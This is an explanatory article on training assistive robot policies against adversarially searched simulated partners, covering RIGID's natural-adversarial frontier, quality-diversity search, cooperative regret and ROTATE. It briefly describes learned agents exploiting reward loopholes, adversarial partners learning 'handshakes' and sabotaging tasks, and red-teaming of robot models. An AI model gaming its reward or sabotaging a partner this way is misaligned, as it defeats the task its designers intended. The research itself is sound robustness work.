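# Training robot policies on adversarially discovered failure cases

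## Robots, partners and why trained policies fail

Training on adversarially discovered failure cases is meant to make a learned robot controller more dependable around people. Engineers train the robot in simulation with a simulated person, search for movements of that person that make the robot fail, and then train the robot further on a mixture of those cases and ordinary ones. The clearest example is assistive robotics, where a robot arm feeds, bathes or scratches someone who cannot easily manage alone, so it has to work in contact with a moving body. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated arm that scratches an itch.

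### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error against a numerical score. At each time step the robot takes in an observation and performs an action, the simulator works out the result, and a *reward* function rates that result with a number. The *robot policy* is the learned function that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

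$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over everything random in an episode.

Trained policies are attractive for robotics because the heavy computation happens before deployment, as Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. A trained policy produces each action by evaluating a network, whereas a planning method would search through many possible action sequences between movements. However, the policy's behaviour depends on the situations included in its training.

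Most of the robot experiments here use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that improves a policy in small steps. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates whether each action led to more or less return than the policy normally gets from that situation, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less. The batch covers only situations that the old policy reached, so a large change to the policy could lead the robot into situations where the estimates no longer hold. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one. Once a good action's probability has risen by a set margin, 30 per cent in He and colleagues' experiments, raising it further does not improve the objective that PPO maximizes. After a few passes, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one. Lee calls PPO a common practical default where simulators can easily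 generate fresh data, but warns that the margin limits only the incentive to change the policy and does not guarantee safety.

PPO can also start from a saved policy. Resuming reinforcement learning in this way, instead of starting afresh, is *continued training*.

### Two agents and one reward

The itch-scratching task comes from *Assistive Gym*, a simulator of six care tasks. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) built it because trials with real people are costly and carry a risk of injury. The robot holds a small tool and earns reward for bringing it close to a target on the person's right arm and for making small scratching motions there with less than 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag. Its observations include its own joint positions, the force at the tool, and the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder. An episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 simulated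 seconds, and training one policy took 50,000 episodes.

The simulated person can also be an agent, with a policy that moves their arm. A *partner* is the other agent in the task, real or simulated, whose actions change what the robot faces. The robot and its partner receive the same reward. He et al. added hidden information by placing the itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm and letting only the person know which. The robot has to infer the location from how the person moves. It succeeds if it keeps up meaningful contact for 25 steps of a 100-step episode, and both agents lose reward when it touches the body elsewhere.

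The standard formal model for such a task is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the possible states, a set of actions and observations for each agent, a rule $T$ that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted, and a single reward function $R$. "Decentralized" means that each agent acts on its own observations, and "partially observable" that those observations may leave out part of the state, such as the itch. The expected return then belongs to a pair of policies, $\pi_R$ for the robot and $\pi_H$ for the human:

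$$J(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t)\right]$$

In this setting, a robot policy's score depends on its partner, so a figure such as "95 per cent success" means little unless the reader knows which partner the robot had.

Researchers commonly obtain the simulated person by training both agents together on the shared reward. Erickson and colleagues found that the best robot's success rate at scratching rose from 54 per cent with a person who held still to 68 per cent with one who had learned to cooperate, for instance by rotating the arm to expose its underside. The average gain across five tasks was 30.4 percentage points. A study by He and colleagues froze the human half of such a pair and trained a new robot policy to assist it, and the new policy succeeded almost every time with that one person.

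### How a policy comes to depend on one partner

A frozen partner is, from the robot's side, part of the environment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used exactly this device: they placed a model of a human player inside the simulator and treated its choices as part of the dynamics. If the partner chooses its action from the current state, the robot faces the transition probabilities

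$$P_{\pi_H}(s' \mid s, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a^R, a^H)$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. A different person leaves the physics $T$ untouched but changes $P$. Training against one partner fits the policy to one such $P$, and nothing in the return discourages it from relying on that partner's quirks. Suppose the simulated person always lifts the elbow when the itch is on the forearm. A policy that waits for the elbow to rise will score as well in training as one that could also cope with a still arm.

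Agents do develop quirks of this kind. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) separately trained a population of agents on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game and common test bed. Placed in the same spot below a pot with an onion in hand, some agents tended to move left and others to move up or use the pot. Either habit works with a partner that shares it. The team also built a simpler task where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents that had trained over many goal positions, but only with copies of themselves, coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained against a varied, frozen population. The higher-scoring agents also had a component for predicting the next state, so partner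 variety may not explain the whole difference.

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the situations a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use. In a two-agent task, the mismatch can compound. An unfamiliar movement by the partner puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, where it responds with a poorly suited action. That action leads to another unfamiliar state, and the partner then responds to that.

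A robot may score lower with a new partner simply because that partner is worse at the task, so a lower score does not prove that the robot's policy is the cause. To control for this, Carroll and colleagues trained a reference agent with the same human model they used for testing. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored far below that reference, so the partner's lack of skill could not explain all of the loss. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

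The size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of training partners. In *Assistax*, a benchmark of five care tasks, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) trained robots with five simulated people and tested them with 625 others. Returns dropped markedly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences about the speed and force of touch. But the researchers had deliberately chosen an unrepresentative training group, the five people who cared most about speed. The drop was much smaller when they trained the robots with more people or chose the people at random.

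### Random variation, unfamiliar people and deliberate search

Some failures come from random variation. Erickson and colleagues include such variation in their simulator, which gives each simulated person a tremor of up to 20 degrees, muscles with as little as a quarter of normal strength, or joints with as little as half their normal range. It also shifts the robot's starting position by up to five centimetres in each direction. Training on these variations prepares a policy for typical disturbances, but they aren't chosen to target the policy's weaknesses, so a rare but damaging combination may never come up.

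Other failures occur when a plausible partner behaves in a way that was missing from training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes what happens when a human player leaves plates on several counters. The trained agents stop making progress. They stand in corners or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they can perform every remaining step. The partner's preferences may also be missing from training. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player who dislikes onions makes tomato soup, which takes more moves for the same reward. An agent trained only with partners who made onion soup spoils the tomato soup. For an itch-scratching task, *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2022) created unfamiliar people by varying how active the person was and where the itch was, and held out some itch positions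 for testing.

An *adversarial partner* is a partner policy trained to make one frozen robot policy do badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates such deliberate attacks from the noise and modelling errors that any deployed system meets, and surveys ways of using the attacks for training. Optimisation can find failures that random sampling would miss for a very long time, but it can also produce movements that no person would make. A policy may also break under a small adversarial disturbance and yet handle much larger natural ones, as He and colleagues point out. A successful attack therefore shows that a failure exists in the simulator, but not how often anyone would run into it.

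### What "adversarial" means in a cooperative task

The word "adversarial" comes from settings with an opponent, and its meaning changes when both sides want the same thing. Carroll and colleagues show why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The opponent then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. A policy that is safe against a perfect opponent can only gain from a weaker one, but there is no such protection when success depends on a partner's help. This may be why training an agent against itself worked so well for Go but carries over badly to assistance.

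In a competitive game, a real opponent would exploit the weakness that an attack reveals, so the attack is a fair test however strange it looks. In a shared-reward task, a partner that lowers the robot's return also lowers its own, and a person with an itch gains nothing by dodging the scratcher. The adversarial partner is best understood as a way to search for movements that a well-meaning person might make out of habit, weakness or surprise. The search therefore needs some limit on how strange the movements can be. Some attacks are also useless for training because no policy could succeed against them, such as when the partner keeps the itchy arm out of reach.

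### The training loop

The whole procedure is a loop:

1. **Freeze the robot.** Its policy stays fixed, so that the search has a stationary target.
2. **Search for failures.** An algorithm looks for partner behaviour that lowers the return of this policy.
3. **Select some of them.** Cases that are impossible or too far from human movement make poor training material.
4. **Mix them with ordinary partners.** An *ordinary partner* behaves as in the original training or in recorded normal interaction. The *adversarial share* is the fraction of episodes that use the new cases.
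5. **Continue training** from the existing policy on this mixture.
6. **Attack again.** A new adversary trains against the new policy, because the old adversaries exploited weaknesses of the old one.

The next sections cover how to search for failures and which failures can teach the robot anything. One section then covers mixing in adversarial cases and continued training, because the share of adversarial cases affects both what the robot gains and what it may forget. A separate section covers the renewed attack. He and colleagues suggest that their retraining step can be seen as a variant of DAgger, an imitation method that collects expert actions for the states a learner reaches, or as automatic curriculum learning, in which an algorithm picks training tasks to suit the learner's current ability. Each comparison has its own section, followed by the results with people and physical robots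 and a final assessment of the evidence.

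## Finding partner behaviours that make a robot fail

Once engineers freeze the robot's policy, finding a harmful partner becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The frozen robot policy $\pi_R$ is now part of the simulated person's environment, just as a frozen partner was part of the robot's, and a new partner policy trains on the task reward with its sign flipped:

$$\tilde{\pi}_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H} \left[-J(\pi_R, \pi'_H)\right]$$

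PPO or any other standard algorithm can work on this problem. It only has to run the robot policy in the simulator and record the reward, so it doesn't need access to the policy's weights. The difficulty is that the flipped reward does not favour movements a person would make.

### What an unconstrained search finds

In the itch-scratching task, He and colleagues found that a partner trained only to lower the reward learns to hide its arm. The robot fails, but engineers learn almost nothing about its policy. When the team also rewarded the partner for ordinary-looking movement, the search found a more worrying failure, in which a small jerk of the arm sent the robot flailing and spinning. A jerk like that could happen in normal use.

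Researchers in neighbouring fields have also found that the most damaging behaviour can be unrealistic. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied a robot arm that a user steers with a joystick. The most damaging user would push the stick steadily in the wrong direction, which is easy to discover but unlikely to happen. For self-driving cars, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, describe an earlier "suicidal pedestrian" framework that trains simulated pedestrians to collide with vehicles. They warn that a car tuned against overly aggressive pedestrians may become too defensive around real ones, so tuning against an unrealistic adversary can do harm as well as waste effort.

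Requiring the adversary to be a good partner for somebody may not fix this. For example, the search could reward a partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the robot. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues describe how this can fail in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025). The partner learns a "handshake", a pattern of moves that a copy will complete and a stranger won't, and sabotages the task if the handshake fails. It can then earn the reward without behaving like any real collaborator.

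### The RIGID objective

RIGID, the search method that He and colleagues developed, limits how far the adversary may depart from an ordinary partner. If $\pi_H$ is the ordinary partner, the search problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi'_H} J(\pi_R, \pi'_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is a *divergence*, a number that is zero when the two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories (records of single episodes) and grows as the distributions become more different. Research on image classifiers uses a similar limit, where $\delta$ caps how much an attacker may alter a picture, and usually fixes it at one value. There is no obvious value for human movement. A tight limit could rule out the interesting failures, while a loose one allows the hidden arm again.

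RIGID therefore covers the whole range. It replaces the hard limit with a price $\lambda$ on each unit of divergence:

$$\tilde{\pi}_H(\lambda) = \arg\max_{\pi'_H} \left[-J(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)\right]$$

When $\lambda = 0$, unusual movement carries no penalty and the problem reduces to the unconstrained search. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary does best by copying the ordinary partner, and the robot performs well. For values in between, a departure from ordinary movement helps the adversary only if it lowers the robot's return by more than $\lambda$ times the divergence it adds. The adversary therefore tends to make small changes that lower the return a lot, such as the jerk of the arm.

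### Estimating naturalness with a classifier

Both partner policies are neural networks, and there is no practical formula for the divergence between the behaviours they produce. RIGID estimates it from sample trajectories with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the adversary's trajectories from ordinary ones. Its output $C(\tau)$ for a trajectory $\tau$ should be close to $+1$ for the adversary and close to $-1$ for the ordinary partner, so training minimizes the squared errors:

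$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'_H}\left[(C(\tau) - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_H}\left[(C(\tau) + 1)^2\right]$$

Let $p'(\tau)$ and $p(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a trajectory under the adversary and the ordinary partner. Setting the derivative to zero separately for each trajectory gives the best possible discriminator:

$$C^*(\tau) = \frac{p'(\tau) - p(\tau)}{p'(\tau) + p(\tau)}$$

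The score is 0 for a trajectory equally likely under both policies and approaches 1 for one that only the adversary would produce. He and colleagues use the average of $C(\tau)^2$ over the adversary's trajectories as the divergence term. With an ideal discriminator, this corresponds to a $\chi^2$ divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The ordinary data consisted of 40 trajectories, about ten minutes of interaction between a synthetic person and the robot policy trained to assist them. Training alternates between one PPO step for the adversary and one gradient step for the discriminator, so that the two improve at a similar pace. This scheme comes from *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which rewards a learner for movements that a discriminator cannot distinguish from demonstrations. RIGID also rewards its adversary for making the robot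 fail.

Such training is unstable. With only 40 examples of ordinary behaviour, the discriminator can come to rely on details of the adversary's current movements early in training and then stop giving useful feedback. To prevent this, the team added noise to the joint readings, scaled to how much each joint normally moves, and gradually reduced the noise. They also gave errors on ordinary trajectories four times as much weight.

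### Tracing the frontier

Each value of $\lambda$ produces one adversary, which RIGID plots as a point. The horizontal coordinate is *naturalness*, the share of the adversary's trajectories that the discriminator classifies as ordinary. The vertical coordinate is *adversarialness*, the robot's negated reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To set the ends of this scale, He and colleagues acted out harmless and harmful movements in virtual reality and measured the robot's reward.

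The *natural-adversarial frontier* joins the outermost points. An adversary belongs on it if no other adversary beats it on one coordinate without losing on the other. The curve drops steeply for a robust robot, because only very strange movements cause trouble, but for a fragile robot it stays high far to the right, where movements look ordinary. A smaller area under the curve indicates a more robust policy, but it can still hide an isolated movement that is very dangerous, so the team recommends looking at the full curve too.

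Choosing the values of $\lambda$ takes some care. As $\lambda$ rises, the adversary tends to switch abruptly from one kind of movement to another, and its naturalness jumps. Evenly spaced values could leave a large gap in the middle of the curve, which is where the natural-looking failures are. RIGID fills the gap in rounds:

1. Train adversaries at values of $\lambda$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0.00001 to 10 in the experiments.
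2. Find the two values between which naturalness changes the most.
3. Train the next batch between those two values, and repeat.

He and colleagues ran three rounds, with six values for each of three random seeds, so one curve took 54 training runs. Each run used about half a million simulation steps and 12 CPU core hours, or 648 core hours in total. That is roughly ten hours on a 64-core machine if the work divides perfectly. The curve describes a single frozen policy, so engineers have to repeat all 54 runs each time they retrain it.

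These robot policies rarely failed with their training partner, but RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of these failures, the robot struck the person's head. Two policies that differed only in their random training seed also had noticeably different areas.

That variation makes small differences in area hard to interpret, because each method has only one reported area. The ordinary PPO policy had an area of 0.630. A policy trained with three different simulated people had 0.584, but its success rate with ordinary partners was only 83 per cent. The method from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, which trains with many simulated people and learns to represent how they differ, had 0.668. By this measure it was slightly less robust than ordinary PPO, although He and colleagues describe both methods as improvements.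 Continued training on failures that RIGID had found gave the lowest area, 0.473. The gaps between the other three could easily come from the choice of seed.

### Checking the frontier against people

If the frontier marks the worst that can happen at each level of naturalness, then the behaviour of people who interact with the same robot should fall below it. He et al. tested this in virtual reality with a headset and a hand controller. Eight novices watched a few successful episodes and then let the robot assist them while they moved in their own way. An expert from the research team then tried to make the robot fail.

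All of the users' behaviour fell below the curves of the two robot policies tested. When the team matched a user's movement with a RIGID movement of the same naturalness, the RIGID movement harmed the robot's performance more. The expert did cause failures, but according to He and colleagues, mostly through exaggerated movements. The expert also found one policy easier to break, because extending the arm was enough to make the robot rotate. That policy had the larger area, as expected, but the agreement rests on two policies and the impressions of one person who had helped to build the method.

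The team also tested whether the naturalness score matches human judgement. Fifteen novices watched reference episodes of the synthetic person with its robot. They then saw pairs of movements with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a user, and rated which was closer to the reference. They saw no large difference, as expected from the similar scores.

Two smaller studies, each with five novices and 30 pairs of trajectories, tested the two coordinates separately. In the first, the trajectories in each pair had similar naturalness but differed by more than 0.3 in adversarialness. Participants rated how well the robot scratched and how much danger it caused, and they rated the more adversarial episodes as more dangerous. In the second, the trajectories in each pair had similar adversarialness but differed by more than 0.3 in naturalness. Participants found that the movements with higher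 naturalness scores looked more like the reference.

These results suggest that the two coordinates measure roughly what they should. But the participants compared movements with a synthetic person, so their ratings measure how closely a movement resembles that person. They don't measure how often real people with itches, tremors or limited mobility would move like this.

### Where the frontier can mislead

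The most important limit is that "natural" in the experiments means close to a simulated person whose movements came from training alongside a robot. A real person may have normal habits that this simulated person lacks, and those habits would score as unnatural. He and colleagues point out that recordings of real interactions could replace the synthetic data. This would shift the frontier without changing their method.

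The discriminator also has no memory, so it can recognize an odd posture but has trouble with an odd sequence of ordinary ones, such as reaching out, pulling back and reaching out again at a strange pace. The failures RIGID finds therefore depend mostly on particular states and seldom on timing.

For the scratching task, the team's discriminator scores naturalness using features that include the robot's pose and the contact forces. An episode could therefore score as less natural because the robot reacted wildly, even if the person moved normally. The score would then push some of the most relevant failures to the left of the plot and make the policy look safer than it is.

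Imperfect training has a similar effect. Each adversary comes from a noisy optimization that may not find the worst behaviour, so the measured curve will tend to lie below the true one. He and colleagues saw evidence of such gaps when they replaced the discriminator with *maximum mean discrepancy*, a statistic that compares two sets of trajectories without training a classifier. This version was weaker in some cases but found failures that the original search had missed. They suggest combining several measures of naturalness, and note that RIGID won't work where the reward is so sparse that an adversary cannot learn.

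### Keeping many different failures

RIGID keeps the most damaging adversary it can find at each level of naturalness. If two adversaries at the same level expose unrelated weaknesses, RIGID drops the less damaging one, although an engineer would want to know about both. *Quality-diversity* search addresses this by collecting the worst failure of each kind.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis applied it to the joystick-controlled arm, which guesses the bottle that the user wants and helps to reach it. A scenario consisted of the positions of the bottles and five sideways disturbances, of up to 5 centimetres each, to the user's intended path. Its score $f$ was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, with a cut-off at 10 seconds. The designers also chose features along which the failures should differ, such as the distance between the bottles and the total deviation in the user's path. These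 features define a grid, and the search tries to put a high-scoring scenario $\theta_i$ in each of its $M$ cells:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)$$

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, begins with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly, simulates the result and works out which grid cell it belongs to. It keeps the new scenario if that cell is empty or if the new scenario beats the one already there. Because every stored scenario can serve as a starting point, a mild failure in one cell may lead to a severe one in a neighbouring cell.

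After 10,000 simulations with two bottles, MAP-Elites had filled 63.0 per cent of the grid for bottle distance and path deviation. Random sampling filled 48.4 per cent, and CMA-ES, a strong optimizer that looks for a single worst case, filled 38.9 per cent. Random sampling fills less of the grid than MAP-Elites because independent disturbances usually add up to a moderate total, so it rarely produces very steady or very erratic users.

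The grid also revealed an unexpected failure. When one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer one even though the user was steering almost perfectly towards the farther one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a term in the robot's cost function that made it overconfident near any bottle. When they removed the term, the robot reached the right bottle. A simple model of a person can also make a failure look more permanent than it is. A real user could have freed the robot by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but the simulated user never did this.

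Later work made the search more efficient. Failures that run out the clock all receive the same score, so their scores can't guide an optimizer. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a remedy that gives each cell a threshold, which rises gradually whenever a scenario lands there. If five scenarios in a row land in the same cell with a score of 100, and the threshold starts at 0 and closes half the gap each time, they count as improvements over it of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The search therefore shifts gradually towards cells it has visited less.

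Simulation time is another obstacle when an interaction lasts minutes. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario, ran the quality-diversity search on the predictions, and simulated only a selection of the results. They then retrained the network on those simulations, which corrected the prediction errors that the search had exploited. With the same number of simulations, this approach clearly beat random search in all three test settings and MAP-Elites in two of them.

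Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the failures on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. In one, the robot guessed wrongly which package the person would label next, headed for the same one and had to turn back. This shows that the failure can happen outside the simulator, but the team is clear that it does not show how often. The search also exposed mistakes in the simulator, such as package positions that the simulated arm could not reach but the real one could. An optimizer will find failures caused by such mistakes as readily as real weaknesses, so engineers need to replay failures before training on them.

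Both studies tested robots that plan with hand-written cost functions, and their searches adjusted only a handful of numbers. In the main package experiments, the search varied only the package positions and kept the model of the person fixed. RIGID searches a much larger space of neural-network policies that can react to the robot at every step. The two approaches could be combined, for instance by making naturalness one dimension of the grid. He and colleagues list quality-diversity methods among the ways to speed up RIGID.

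### Other definitions of a plausible person

Fontaine and Nikolaidis kept their simulated users plausible by capping the disturbances and left realism to future work. More recent methods include definitions of plausible behaviour, which differ a good deal.

Chaudhary and colleagues restrict the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. They first trained the model on games of Overcooked, a cooking game, between varied, cooperative agents. The model turns a short list of numbers into a complete partner policy. They then froze the model and let the adversary choose only the numbers. The adversary earns reward when the chosen partner does much worse with the agent standing in for the robot than with a copy of itself, so it has little reason to pick partners that are simply incompetent. The frozen model is meant to rule out handshakes and sabotage, since its training games contained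 neither. This seems reasonable, but like RIGID it defines plausible behaviour by reference to simulated agents, so the search will probably miss human habits that were absent from the training games.

Wang and colleagues instead generate pedestrians from a psychological model of how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross and begin to walk. Earlier research had checked this model against people in a driving simulator. The team sampled 100 individuals with different perceptual, cognitive and motor characteristics. For each one, it searched for the moment of encounter that left the smallest time gap between the pedestrian and the car at the crossing point, and counted a gap under 1.5 seconds as adversarial. The search could choose who crossed and when, but not how they moved, so every dangerous case involved behaviour that the model could produce. Unsafe encounters occurred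 only with certain individuals and timings. This approach requires someone to build and validate a model of the behaviour first, and the demonstration covered only encounters between one pedestrian and one car at one zebra crossing.

For close physical contact, a learned measure of realistic motion is still the more practical choice. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) uses a discriminator to keep simulated people realistic while a robot helps them move. Without it, the simulated people adopted unnatural postures and exploited loopholes in the reward, even though nobody had trained them to make the robot fail. Another option is to screen interactions after generating them. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark of human-robot collaboration, generated 2,000 interactions and kept the 786 that passed both automatic checks and manual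 inspection. The inspectors checked whether each interaction was executable and correct, which is an easier standard to meet than looking human.

Searches that change objects instead of people have a simpler task. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move a hazardous object towards the path of the robot's gripper. They reject any scene that is physically invalid, and the original task has to remain feasible. A simulator can check most of these conditions, but it cannot check in the same way whether a person would really make a particular arm movement. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) also varies the surroundings.

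Sometimes a search for the worst case is unnecessary. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robot arms around active people. In its tests, the general-purpose robot model π0 emptied a bin without a collision in 21 per cent of attempts when a person was nearby, and in 16 per cent when the person interrupted. A policy that fails this often still has plenty to learn from ordinary encounters. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the population around a mobile robot instead of using an adversary. A language model answered questions about robot encounters on behalf of 600 fictional people, and a fixed formula turned the answers into walking speeds, reaction times and other quantities within set limits. Putting 202 of these people under time pressure reversed 22.4 per cent of the comparisons between navigation methods when they were judged by the average delay to pedestrians, but only 8.6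 per cent when they were judged by the robot's own travel time. The limits keep each pedestrian physically reasonable, but the team did not fit the formula to observed walking, so the size of the effect in a real crowd is uncertain.

These definitions all assume that more realistic human behaviour is more useful. That holds for judging how much a failure matters, but it is less certain for training. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for highway driving and for receiving handed-over objects with many different models of human behaviour. Common measures of similarity to real human data did not consistently predict which models produced the best policies. Even when the researchers knew exactly how the people in the test would behave, training with different behaviours sometimes worked better than training with those. A high naturalness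 score is therefore not enough to decide whether a failure belongs in the training mixture.

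## Which failures a robot can learn from

A failure is useful for training only if the robot could have done better by acting differently. The most damaging partners are often useless for training because they leave the robot no way to succeed. For example, if the partner keeps the itchy arm out of reach, every attempt to scratch it earns zero reward, so PPO can't learn which attempts are better.

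Training on cases the robot can't solve can also be harmful. When a person's arm is hidden, the robot can't gain anything, but it can avoid the penalty for touching other parts of the body by staying back. It may then also keep its distance from people who are only slow to offer their arm. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, warn of the same effect in driving, where training on unavoidable collisions can make a car overly cautious without teaching it to avoid accidents.

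Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate the problem with a small game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the same payoff. One column gives −1 whatever the row, so a column player who wants to minimize the payoff always picks it, and the row player learns nothing about which row is better. The same thing happened in a task where two agents earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour. The adversary collected no coins, and an agent trained against it got a reward of 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent trained with copies of itself.

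### Cooperative regret

A better search looks for partners with whom the robot does much worse than it could. The *best response* to a partner is the robot policy that achieves the highest return with that partner. *Cooperative regret* is the gap between that return and the current robot's return:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \underbrace{\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_H)}_{V^*(\pi_H)} - J(\pi_R, \pi_H)$$

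Consider three partners in a task where the highest possible return is 10:

| Partner | Return with best response | Return with current robot | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual but willing | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Familiar | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A search that minimizes the robot's return selects the blocker, while one that maximizes regret selects the unusual but willing partner, because a different robot policy would gain 8 points with that partner.

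Chaudhary and colleagues compared minimizing return with maximizing regret in Overcooked, using their frozen generative model of partners for both. The return-minimizing search kept finding the same small group of poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The regret-maximizing search found new kinds of partner as training went on, and the agent trained with it performed better. Restricting the adversary to plausible partners was therefore not enough to make it effective for training.

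In practice, nobody knows the exact best response, so Chaudhary and colleagues use a copy of the partner in its place. This makes sense in a game where both players can do similar jobs. A robot arm and a person with an itch can't swap places, so engineers would have to train a new robot policy for that person. If the new policy succeeds, the failure is solvable, but if it fails, the failure may still be solvable by a better-trained policy.

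A robot may also be able to avoid a failure with any one partner but not with all of them. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that must pick up different objects at the same moment. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. A robot could respond perfectly to either one, but if it can't tell them apart in advance, it will sometimes fail with at least one of them, so some regret will remain however long it trains.

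### Keeping the partner competent

Choosing partners by regret alone can select one who is bad for everyone. In another small game from Wang and colleagues, the partner chooses X or Y and the robot chooses A or B. With X, both get 5 whatever the robot does. With Y, both get 1 if the robot chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The regret with X is always zero, while the regret with Y is positive unless the robot always chooses A. Maximizing regret therefore leads to a partner who chooses Y, with whom no robot can earn more than 1 point.

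ROTATE, the training method that Wang and colleagues developed, counters this with a bonus for competence. A partner counts as competent if some robot policy can earn at least a chosen return $K$ with it. The simplest version of the objective adds the best-response return, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the regret:

$$\max_{\pi_H}\left[\mathrm{CR}(\pi_R, \pi_H) + \lambda V^*(\pi_H)\right]$$

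The weight determines how competent the selected partner must be. Let $R_{\max}$ be the highest best-response return available with any partner, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest return that any partner can force on the current robot. Regret is never negative, so a fully competent partner scores at least $\lambda R_{\max}$. The partner that wins the search must score at least as much:

$$V^*(\pi_H) - J(\pi_R, \pi_H) + \lambda V^*(\pi_H) \ge \lambda R_{\max}$$

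Since $J(\pi_R, \pi_H)$ can't be lower than $R_{\min}$, it follows that

$$V^*(\pi_H) \ge \frac{\lambda R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{\lambda + 1}$$

To guarantee a competence of $K$, the weight must therefore satisfy

$$\lambda \ge \frac{K - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - K}$$

With a best return of 10, a worst return of 0 and a required competence of 8, the weight $\lambda$ must be at least $(8-0)/(10-8) = 4$. A weight of 1 would guarantee a return of only 5. The theorem assumes that the search finds the true maximum, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not do.

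A large bonus can also favor failures that the robot can't learn from. In the game with X and Y, any weight above 0.25 makes X the winner, but the robot learns nothing from X because both of the robot's actions earn the same reward there.

### Sabotage after a good start

Measuring competence only at the start of an episode leaves a loophole. Imagine a fourth partner who works perfectly with a robot that approaches from the right but refuses to help for the rest of the episode if it approaches from the left. The best response approaches from the right and earns 10. The current robot always approaches from the left and earns 0, so the regret is 10. With $\lambda = 4$, this partner scores $10 + 40 = 50$, which is higher than the willing partner's score of $8 + 40 = 48$.

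In principle, the robot could learn to approach from the right. But no action helps once the partner has folded their arms, and a robot that almost never approaches from the right is unlikely to discover that option.

Wang and colleagues call this incentive *sabotage*. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in states it visits with the current robot, so that no robot could do well from there. They apply the term to the objective because the same behaviour can have an innocent cause. In their example, a robot chef in a narrow kitchen shuts down for the rest of the episode when someone comes too close. Its designers may have wanted a safety stop, or a regret-maximizing search may have produced this behaviour because stopping hurts the other agent.

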